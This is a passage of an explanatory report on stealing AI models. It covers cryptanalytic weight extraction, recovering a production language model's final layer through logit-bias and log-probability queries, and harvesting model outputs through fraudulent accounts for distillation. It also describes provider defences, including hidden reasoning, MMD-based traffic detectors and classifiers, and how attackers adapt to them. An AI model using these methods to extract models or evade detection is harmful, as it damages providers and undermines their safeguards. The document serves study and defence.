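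The complete demonstrations published since then have used much smaller networks. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) recovers networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, trained on digits and pictures of clothing. It recovers every neuron except those that are never or almost never on. The copies agreed with the victims on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs, though agreement on real pictures may differ. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) attacks LeNet-5, a small network from the 1990s for reading digits. It reports only partial experiments on a network with 3,072 inputs, the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, and its running-time estimate for that network uses a count that required access to the victim's weights.

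### Depth, precision and other kinds of neuron

Canales-Martínez and colleagues found 64-bit arithmetic sufficient for their eight-layer network, but they expect that much deeper networks may need more precision because rounding errors accumulate. They estimate that the number of digits needed should grow only polynomially with the size of the network.

The type of neuron matters because the attack needs sharp changes in slope. Canales-Martínez and colleagues say their method would extend to other functions made of straight pieces, but not to smooth ones such as the sigmoid, which has no critical points. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) covers neurons that multiply negative totals by a number learned in training. Its attack recovers such networks from raw outputs, all the probabilities, or only the top few probabilities. The paper leaves hard labels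 and networks with very wide layers as open problems.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) cites attacks on several more functions, including ELU, which is curved for negative totals. The paper's own attack targets a component found in many recent language models, but it works on that component in isolation. A customer of a language-model service can't send numbers directly into one block of the network or read its output.

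Researchers are also trying to extract weights without knowing the network's architecture, as in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) and, for image networks, *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026). Defences have had less attention. Kurian and Aysu proposed what they called the first defence against these attacks, and *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) claims to break it.

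### The last layer of a language model

None of these methods works on a commercial language model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) give several reasons. Language models take words as input, and an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount. The models are also thousands of times larger than the networks extracted so far, with different kinds of neuron and more complicated components, and their services return numbers with limited precision. Carlini and colleagues therefore started from the output end instead and attacked only the final layer.

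A language model first turns the prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. Its length, the hidden width, is typically a few thousand. The final layer multiplies the hidden vector by a table of weights to produce a score, called a logit, for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens. Because there are far more logits than numbers in the hidden vector, the logits can't all vary independently.

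Suppose a model has a vocabulary of six words and a hidden width of two. The final layer stores two weights for each word. For prompts A, B and C, the hidden vectors are (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 5). The attacker sees only the three columns of logits, one for each prompt.

| Word | Secret weights | Logits for A | Logits for B | Logits for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
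| fox | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| ran | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| sat | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 15 |
| the | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 | 5 |

Every number in column C is twice the number in column A plus the number in column B. For "sat", 2 × 4 + 7 = 15. The third answer therefore adds no information, and neither would any later one. The number of answers needed to build all the others is called the rank, and here it is two, the same as the hidden width. If the width had been three, the third answer almost certainly couldn't have been built from the first two.

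From columns A and B, the attacker also learns the final layer in a scrambled form. Column A is the first column of secret weights plus twice the second, and column B is three times the first plus the second. The attacker can't work out these multipliers, because the earlier layers could compensate for any such mixing without changing the model's output. For a model with a hidden width of 2,048, about 4.2 million multipliers remain unknown.

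Real logits contain rounding errors, so no answer is an exact mixture of the others. The attacker instead computes the singular values of the collected answers, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and looks for a sharp drop. Carlini and colleagues tested this on six public models and found the width to within one for five of them. The exception was GPT-2 Small, for which they got 757 instead of 768, and they showed that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

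### Getting the logits out of a commercial service

OpenAI's service returned the logarithms of the probabilities for the five most likely tokens instead of all the logits. It also let customers encourage or discourage particular words by adding a number, called a logit bias, to the logits of tokens they chose.

Together, these two features let an attacker find every logit relative to the top one. For prompt A in the example, "sat" has the highest logit, 4. If the attacker adds 10 to the logit of "fox", it rises from 3 to 13, and the log-probability of "fox" becomes 9 higher than that of "sat". Subtracting the 10 shows that "fox" was 1 below "sat". Each query can do this for four tokens, so a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries per prompt. Carlini and colleagues reduced the number of queries by making the model repeat one token, which revealed logits at several positions in a single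 reply. An attacker who wants only the width needs logits for just a few more tokens than the width.

With OpenAI's permission, the team attacked five of its models.

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
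| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the team not to publish the last two. According to the paper's results table, the team extracted the final layers of only ada and babbage, to protect the other models' weights. After allowing for the unknown mixing, the typical error in a weight was below 0.0007. The team then deleted the data.

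Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. They collected nearly 6,000 complete answers from a version of gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024 and saw the singular values drop between positions 4,600 and 4,650. Because developers usually choose a power of two for the width, Finlayson and colleagues guessed that it was 4,096 and that a few hundred faulty answers had inflated the estimate. Most known models of that width have around seven billion parameters. That total is plausible for gpt-3.5-turbo but rests on two assumptions about how OpenAI builds its models, and Finlayson and colleagues add that it could be much higher if the model uses only some of its parameters for each token.

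### How the providers responded

Before Carlini and colleagues published the attack, OpenAI and Google both changed their services to prevent it or make it more expensive. The paper doesn't say exactly what each company did, but it describes the possible defenses. Removing the logit bias would stop the attack but hurt customers who rely on that feature. A provider could instead refuse requests that use both the bias and log-probabilities, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. It could also add false dimensions to the final layer, as Carlini and colleagues did in a test that made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide.

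An attacker can still recover logits when the log-probabilities are hidden, by raising the bias on a token until the model outputs it and using binary search to find the bias needed. The team's best such method needs 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities are visible. Finlayson and colleagues write that OpenAI appeared to be relying on this inefficiency for protection. They also show that once an attacker has collected enough full sets of a model's logits to know how the logits depend on one another, recovering each further set takes far fewer queries.

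Finlayson and colleagues don't think providers need to close the gap. A model's possible answers form a signature that changes when the developer retrains the final layer. Customers could use it to check which model they are paying for, or to detect an unannounced update. If the answers change but the signature doesn't, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model.

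Recovering a language model's final layer does not give an attacker the model's abilities. The layer only converts hidden vectors into scores for words, and it is a small part of the model. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's public model, it has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, less than 2% of the total. The layers that read the prompt and produce the hidden vectors remain secret, and the attacker can't generate text without them. Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequences of learning the final layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to the layers before it. Someone who wants a model with similar abilities has to train one on text that the victim model produces.

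## Copying large language models through their answers, 2023 to 2026

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, several groups trained free language models on its answers and reported that the models nearly matched it. The developers of one, Vicuna, claimed it had 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by building their own copies.

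The team got most of its data without querying ChatGPT, because users had already posted many of their conversations online. It collected about 50,000 English dialogues from the website ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a public research collection and 10,000 exchanges from chat servers. It used up to 150 million tokens of this text to fine-tune three public models: GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA (7 billion and 13 billion).

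About 70 paid raters then compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer. They judged about 70% of the copies' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on standard tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the copies did no better than the models they had started from, and training on more conversations didn't help.

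The copies had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA wrote a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. Afterwards it did so in 81%, close to the 83% for ChatGPT itself when given the same prompt again. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When the team asked how one learning algorithm improves on another, their best copy produced an overview and a tidy list, much as ChatGPT had, but its explanation was completely wrong. Raters who didn't know the subject could easily miss the error. The team had left coding prompts out of the comparison because the raters couldn't judge the answers reliably.

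Copying a single skill worked better. The team had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions with answers, using ten examples from Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. The table shows each model's score on that test, out of 100.

| Text used for fine-tuning | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | LLaMA, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| General conversations with ChatGPT | 10 | 15 |
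| 6,000 factual questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so the larger copy closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between LLaMA and ChatGPT. Six thousand answers can't contain most of the facts in the test, so the training probably taught LLaMA to give the short answers that the test requires, using facts it already had. Format may also explain part of the drop in the second row, since the test accepts only exact matches and a model trained on chat tends to reply in paragraphs.

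Gudibande and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly draws out what a model learned in its original training, which used roughly a thousand times as much text. Scores rose steadily with the size of the base model but not with the amount of imitation data. They expected imitation to achieve little when the victim model is far stronger than the attacker's base model. They wrote that if the two base models are equally strong, one developer can easily mimic the other's model. The Chinese companies that US developers accused in 2026 train large base models of their own, so an experiment with LLaMA can't show how much those companies could gain from imitation.

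### Reasoning text as training data

The conversations of 2023 consisted mostly of finished answers, which often show little of the reasoning behind them. If someone asks what 18 pens cost at three for $2, for example, the model might reply only "$12". A copy trained on that reply learns to make "12" more likely after this question, which is little help with 24 pencils at four for $3. A fuller reply explains that 18 pens make six groups of three, that each group costs $2, and that 6 × 2 = 12. The copy can learn from each of these steps, and the same steps recur in thousands of other problems.

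The written steps also make each prediction easier. In a made-up example, the copy might give "12" a probability of 0.02 straight after the question, but 0.9 after "6 × 2 =". By the −ln *p* measure used for translators, the error falls from 3.9 to 0.11. Training on the bare answer pushes the weights towards memorising one fact, while training on the full reply mostly teaches the copy to set up the sum. Given a new problem, the copy can then write out its own steps, predicting each one from the problem and the steps before it.

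Chinese researchers have published several experiments of this kind. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In November 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from o1, an OpenAI model that works through problems step by step. Another OpenAI model translated them, giving 10,750 examples in two languages, which the team used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

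Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models. A February 2026 paper from the same university and the delivery company Meituan describes using GPT-4o to write plans that divide a programming problem among several AI agents. Those plans helped train a smaller model to divide problems itself. The Reuters review gives no test scores for any of these models, so it doesn't show how much the practice helped.

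A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction of training on another model's answers was that the result of one expensive query could be reused. A team pays once for the answer to a difficult problem and, if the answer is useful, can train on it as often as it likes.

A strong model can also provide scores for training a weaker one by reinforcement learning. The weaker model writes several answers, the strong model scores each one, and the developer adjusts the weaker model's weights to favour the answers that scored well. Gudibande and colleagues trained only on ChatGPT's text, but they suggested that this kind of feedback might make imitation work better.

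### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of distillation, according to *What is AI distillation?* (Kobie, 2026). DeepSeek had just surprised the industry with R1, a cheap model that writes out its reasoning. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that in February 2026 OpenAI told the US House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' outputs. Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model the same month, according to Lawfare, which covers national security law.

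Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave much larger numbers. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, the company accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

- DeepSeek, with over 150,000 exchanges, had asked Claude to set out the reasoning behind finished answers, step by step. It had also used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning and to find inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions.
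- Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, had over 3.4 million exchanges on coding, data analysis and the use of software tools. Later it tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.
- MiniMax had over 13 million exchanges, mostly on coding and tool use.

The White House took up the accusation in April. In a memo about "industrial-scale" campaigns, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that foreign developers could release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

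In June, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reported the largest count, from a letter that Anthropic had sent to two senators before a hearing on AI. Anthropic wrote that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 a day, and the total is more than six times the number of sentences that Wallace and colleagues sent to each translation service in 2020.

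In July, the US government accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model to build Kimi K3 and of using banned Nvidia chips, according to OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026), an entry in a public record of AI incidents. On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI jointly published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory for American AI developers. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

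Two more company reports appeared that month. One of them, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026. According to the news site WDEZ, Anthropic said it had disrupted attacks by seven China-based labs in that period and added Xiaomi to the companies it had named.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, dated 30 September, describes attempts to read what the company calls protected reasoning, the working that its models leave out of their final answers. OpenAI counted 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. ANI's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* adds that the company found related prompts across more than 15,000 users and had stopped the activity by 28 July.

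The accused companies have said little in public. Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters in June, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately answer the Associated Press in September. Moonshot did, however, tell Chinese media that changes to Kimi K3's architecture had improved the model, and it denied that the gains came from distillation, according to Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*.

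### From traffic to a named company

A provider can count the requests it receives, but it has to infer who sent them and what became of the answers.

| Report | Traffic observed | Sender inferred | Benefit claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Over 16 million exchanges, about 24,000 accounts | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | The labs' progress depends "in significant part" on American models |
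| Anthropic's letter, June | Over 28.8 million exchanges, almost 25,000 accounts | Operators affiliated with Alibaba | Distillation speeds China towards Anthropic's most advanced abilities |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, September | Billions of tokens in millions of exchanges | Six companies | Distillation is the "critical core" of their development |
| OpenAI, September | 16,000 requests in two days, over 4,000 users | For a core cluster, people associated with Moonshot | Extracted reasoning could help others copy its models |

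Anthropic wrote in February that it had identified all three labs "with high confidence" from network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it compared the traffic with that company's product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The post includes none of the underlying records, so outsiders can't check these claims.

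OpenAI wrote that it was unclear whether a single actor was behind all the activity. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that the company offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI didn't say how many of the users had ties to Moonshot or how many attempts succeeded.

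Tom's Hardware reports that independent researchers used the method in early July to extract hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, but could no longer do so after the three companies acknowledged their findings.

Even if a provider identifies the right company, it may not know the purpose of the traffic. Engineers at an AI company may use Claude to write ordinary software, and the three agencies state that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for this. Any business that builds a product on Claude may also send it the same instruction thousands of times. Anthropic bases its case on repetitive requests for one narrow skill coming from hundreds of coordinated accounts, a combination rarely seen in ordinary use.

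The totals may still overstate how much training data the labs collected. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it wrote that the labs had used resellers, at least one of which mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic reported in September that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days. If these came from Moonshot's own customers, Moonshot may have been using Claude to answer them, whether or not it also kept the answers for training.

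### How much the copies gained

If the exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's 150,000 would contain 300 million tokens, twice the largest set that Gudibande and colleagues used, and Alibaba's 28.8 million would contain about 58 billion. Developers train large base models on trillions of tokens, so even Alibaba's total could not replace that training. It would, however, be a very large supply of examples for post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason, write code and use tools.

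Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution makes the same distinction. He told Lin that efforts to block distillation would affect some Chinese labs sooner, because they affect post-training for intermediate releases, while limits on computing power would have a major impact on the initial training of flagship models.

US officials have not agreed on how much the copies gained from distillation. The three agencies called it the core of the companies' development and "not merely a supplement". A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Kratsios had written in April that the copies lack the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor,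 alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

None of the accusers has published the test that would settle the question, a comparison of the same model trained with and without the disputed answers. Only the accused companies could run that test on their own models. The accusers also have interests of their own. Anthropic competes with these companies and has long supported export controls on chips, and it argued in its February post that the companies' rapid progress is not evidence against those controls.

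The closest thing to a test came in the autumn, after US companies had strengthened their safeguards. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed that date. An anonymous person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If so, Z.AI had been relying to some extent on answers from American models. But the claim comes from a single source, and large models often run late for other reasons. On 23 November the company released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

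Anthropic also warned that illicit copies were unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as refusals to help with biological weapons. In 2023, however, Gudibande and colleagues found that their copies wrote less toxic text after training on ChatGPT's answers, because they had learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did. Both can be true, because the 2023 conversations included refusals, while a developer who collects only solved programming problems, or deletes the refusals, gives the copy no refusals to learn from.

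### Models that came out too late

The dates in the advisory's account of DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. The 12 include Claude 3.7, which Anthropic released in February 2025, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September. None of these three could have contributed to the first version of either DeepSeek model, because DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025.

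Later DeepSeek versions explain part of the list. DeepSeek published an updated V3 in March 2025, an updated R1 in May and V3.1 in August, and Claude 3.7 was available before all of them. GPT-5 came out only two weeks before V3.1, so it fits better with V3.2, which DeepSeek released in its final form that December, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits only V3.2.

That reading contradicts the advisory's time limit, because neither GPT-5 nor Claude Sonnet 4.5 was on sale by the middle of 2025. The campaign may have lasted longer than the agencies wrote, or they may have listed every American model that DeepSeek had ever queried. The advisory doesn't say which versions of R1 and V3 it means.

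The error weakens one of the advisory's main arguments. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But that figure is for the first V3, and most of the models on the list did not yet exist when DeepSeek trained it. DeepSeek could still have distilled American models, since GPT-4 and GPT-4o are also on the list and were available well before V3.

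The list for Moonshot has smaller oddities. It includes both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, which are the same Google model. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published, although the advisory is about extracting "restricted proprietary" capabilities.

The agencies also say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but they give no dates. After the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models on 12 June, Anthropic disabled them worldwide that month. By 22 July, the US government was accusing Moonshot over K3. Moonshot would have had to collect the data before the shutdown or after any return of access. Anthropic's September report mentions one distillation case involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model, which is consistent with the agencies' claim.

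### Theft, breach of contract or common practice

The Straits Times notes that distillation is not illegal in itself. The dispute is about permission. OpenAI's terms restrict customers' use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without its consent. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused the three labs of violating "corporate law", but Anthropic's own post refers to its terms of service and regional restrictions.

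Breach of contract is a narrower accusation than theft, and it may not apply to everyone who holds the data. Gudibande and colleagues took most of their ChatGPT conversations from public websites, which anyone can read without opening an OpenAI account or agreeing to OpenAI's terms. Opening accounts under false identities is a separate wrong, regardless of what the customer does with the answers.

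US officials have used stronger language. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* presents the advisory as an accusation of stealing trade secrets. That description fits hidden reasoning better than ordinary answers, since a provider sells its answers to any customer but tries to keep the reasoning secret. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for covert, industrial-scale attacks that "cross the line into IP theft". His wording implies that some distillation is not theft, but he didn't say how to distinguish the two.

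China's commerce ministry called the US claims groundless, described distillation as "a common practice" that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Kobie reports a Chinese counter-claim that American developers have distilled Chinese models. The Chinese state media outlet Global Times objects in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the advisory provides no evidence. The advisory names companies, models and periods but includes no records that readers could use to verify these details.

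Chinese officials took a milder position in private. A US official told Reuters that, at meetings in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but told US officials they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft. They made no firm commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection of its answers begins, according to one person familiar with the discussions. In January, eight Chinese government agencies had issued a policy package that supports distillation for industrial uses but does not tell companies to distil American models.

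### What governments have done

Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June, in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, that US export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation. The government could instead put a company on the Entity List, which bars American firms from selling it certain technology without a licence. According to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, a panel of US agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reported that by mid-October the government had listed no Chinese developer over distillation and had issued no comprehensive policy on it.

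The measures that followed in November dealt with chips. On 23 November, the Commerce Department moved to put a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba on the Entity List. Alibaba called the decision mistaken and said the subsidiary had never diverted restricted chips, according to Bloomberg's *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*.

A broader rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced American computing power to Chinese companies. Under guidance from 1 December, some operators that already provide such services must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. The rule could limit how much computing power Chinese companies have for training on another model's answers, though it doesn't prohibit such training. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company expects the interval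 between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

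## Defending language-model services against copying, 2022 to 2026

When the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying in September 2026, they also made three recommendations to American AI companies:

- Detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks. One warning sign is a new account that immediately uses its full allowance.
- Subtly alter the answers given to suspected copiers, so that the answers are worth less as training data.
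- Share information with other model developers, cloud platforms and resellers, because each may see only part of a campaign.

Anthropic and OpenAI have put much of their effort into hiding their models' reasoning, a measure not on this list.

### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a model's written reasoning can contain information that the final answer leaves out. OpenAI's customers normally see the answer, the model's use of tools and a summary of the reasoning. If a customer asks for the price of 18 pens at three for $2, the summary might mention only that the model counted the groups and multiplied by the price. A copy trained on that summary would learn the general method but not the individual steps.

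Hiding the reasoning is awkward in a long conversation, because the model may need its earlier reasoning to continue. Anthropic's service returns the reasoning encrypted, and the customer's program sends it back with the next message. *Preserved thinking*, an Anthropic help page for developers, describes a check that the company added in 2026. The service returns an error unless the encrypted reasoning comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it.

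The check covers every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. On four other recent models, it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most abuse from new accounts. On some models, encrypted reasoning works only in the account that created it or a linked one.

Legitimate programs also change earlier messages. A coding assistant may replace the start of a long conversation with a summary to save space, or add a tool halfway through. Developers have to either rewrite such programs or let the service discard the affected reasoning. Anthropic warns that discarding it can significantly increase the number of tokens the model produces, and customers pay by the token.

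OpenAI tested its own protections with automated attackers that adapted to the defence. On average, they recovered hidden reasoning in 54.0% of attempts on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra, which has newer safeguards. OpenAI counted 16,000 extraction requests in July. At these rates, about 8,640 of them would have succeeded against the older safeguards and about 32 against the newer ones. People outside the company may still find methods that its automated attackers did not.

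Even if a provider hid all of a model's reasoning, copiers could still train on its answers, summaries and records of tool use. OpenAI writes that a model trained on many harmless answers about code may learn skills that also help with cyberattacks. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for customers to check how the model reached a conclusion, because a summary may omit the step that went wrong.

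### Finding copiers in the traffic

To block copiers, a provider has to distinguish them from customers, which is rarely possible from a single query. Researchers have copied language models using sentences from Wikipedia, reading-comprehension questions and ordinary questions about medicine. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) therefore examines queries in windows of 1,500.

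Suppose 10% of a service's ordinary queries concern medicine and a copier asks only about medicine. A window of 1,500 ordinary queries contains about 150 medical ones, and that number seldom varies by more than 25. If the copier sends 75 of the 1,500 queries, the expected number rises to about 218, which is hard to explain by chance. In a window of 100 queries with the same share from the copier, the expected number rises only from 10 to 14 or 15, which is well within normal variation.

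The detector applies this idea without knowing the copier's subject in advance:

1. Convert every query into an embedding, so that queries with similar meanings get similar lists of numbers.
2. Measure how far the window's embeddings differ from those of past ordinary queries. The measure is called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD.
3. Raise an alarm if the difference is larger than 95% of the differences between pairs of ordinary samples.

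The squared MMD combines three averages:

MMD² = (similarity within the window) + (similarity within the ordinary sample) − 2 × (similarity between the two)

If both sets come from the same traffic, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. For example, if the average similarity is 0.40 among ordinary queries, 0.46 among the window's queries, and 0.39 between the two sets, the result is 0.40 + 0.46 − 2 × 0.39 = 0.08. The provider can set the alarm level from a record of ordinary queries, without examples of attacks.

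Liu and colleagues tested the detector on 14 combinations of copying queries and ordinary queries, taken from four published extraction methods. They compared it with adapted versions of older detectors, including PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues designed for image classifiers, and Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far each query lies from typical ones.

| Share of copying queries in the window | Flagged by MMD | Flagged by Mahalanobis distance | Flagged by PRADA |
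|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 14.2% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100.0% | 91.9% | 58.2% |
| 100% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 77.8% |

Mahalanobis distance caught more of the most diluted attacks, but it also flagged one in seven ordinary windows. PRADA, which had a perfect record against synthetic pictures, did even worse on text. Its original rules raised alarms on 51.6% of honest users and only 49.0% of attackers.

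The 0.3% false-alarm rate amounts to about six of the 2,100 ordinary windows in the test. A service that receives ten million legitimate queries a day would fill about 6,700 windows and get about 20 false alarms. Each alarm covers 1,500 queries, possibly from many customers, so the provider would still have to work out who, if anyone, was copying.

A live service would probably get more false alarms than the test did. The test's ordinary windows came from the same collections as the queries that set the alarm level, so they included no queries from honest customers with unusual needs. A medical publisher that suddenly asked for summaries of thousands of articles could look just like the copier in the example.

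The provider also needs a record of past queries that is free of copying queries. When Liu and colleagues added enough copying queries to make up 5% of the reference collection, the detector flagged 62.7% of ordinary windows. If the US agencies are right that the campaigns began in 2024 or earlier, some providers' records may already contain many such queries. Liu and colleagues also found that attackers who adapted to the detector were somewhat harder to detect when their share of the traffic was small, but their copies were less accurate.

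A real provider has more to go on than the text of the queries, such as payment details, timing and links between accounts.

### Anthropic's results in October 2026

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, published on 12 October 2026, gives an early estimate that new measures had reduced the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99 percent. According to the Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic restricted the movement of reasoning between accounts, added a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract that reasoning, and used bans, usage caps and charges against persistent offenders.

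Anthropic said that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer hidden reasoning tokens than before, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The estimate covers only reasoning tokens, so distillers may still be collecting ordinary answers at a higher rate than it suggests. It also leaves out any extraction that Anthropic has not detected.

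A campaign as large as the one that Anthropic linked to Alibaba would still yield 2.88 million exchanges after a 90% reduction and 288,000 after a 99% reduction. Even 288,000 is almost twice the total that Anthropic reported for DeepSeek, and the team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used only about 5,000 answers from o1. A large reduction makes copying slower and more expensive, but a developer who wants one narrow skill may still get enough answers.

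Anthropic puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, the classifier would wrongly block 10,000 out of ten million legitimate requests. If the same traffic also contained 10,000 extraction attempts and the classifier caught them all, half of the blocked requests would be legitimate.

Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that since 24 September Anthropic has charged for certain blocked requests even when Claude produced no answer. The charge is meant to make repeated extraction attempts expensive, but honest customers who trigger the classifier may also have to pay it.

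Anthropic has also given up income by banning tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began. It says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. Clubic notes that the evidence for the defences comes from internal evaluations and that Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will withstand new techniques.

### Answers that teach a copy badly

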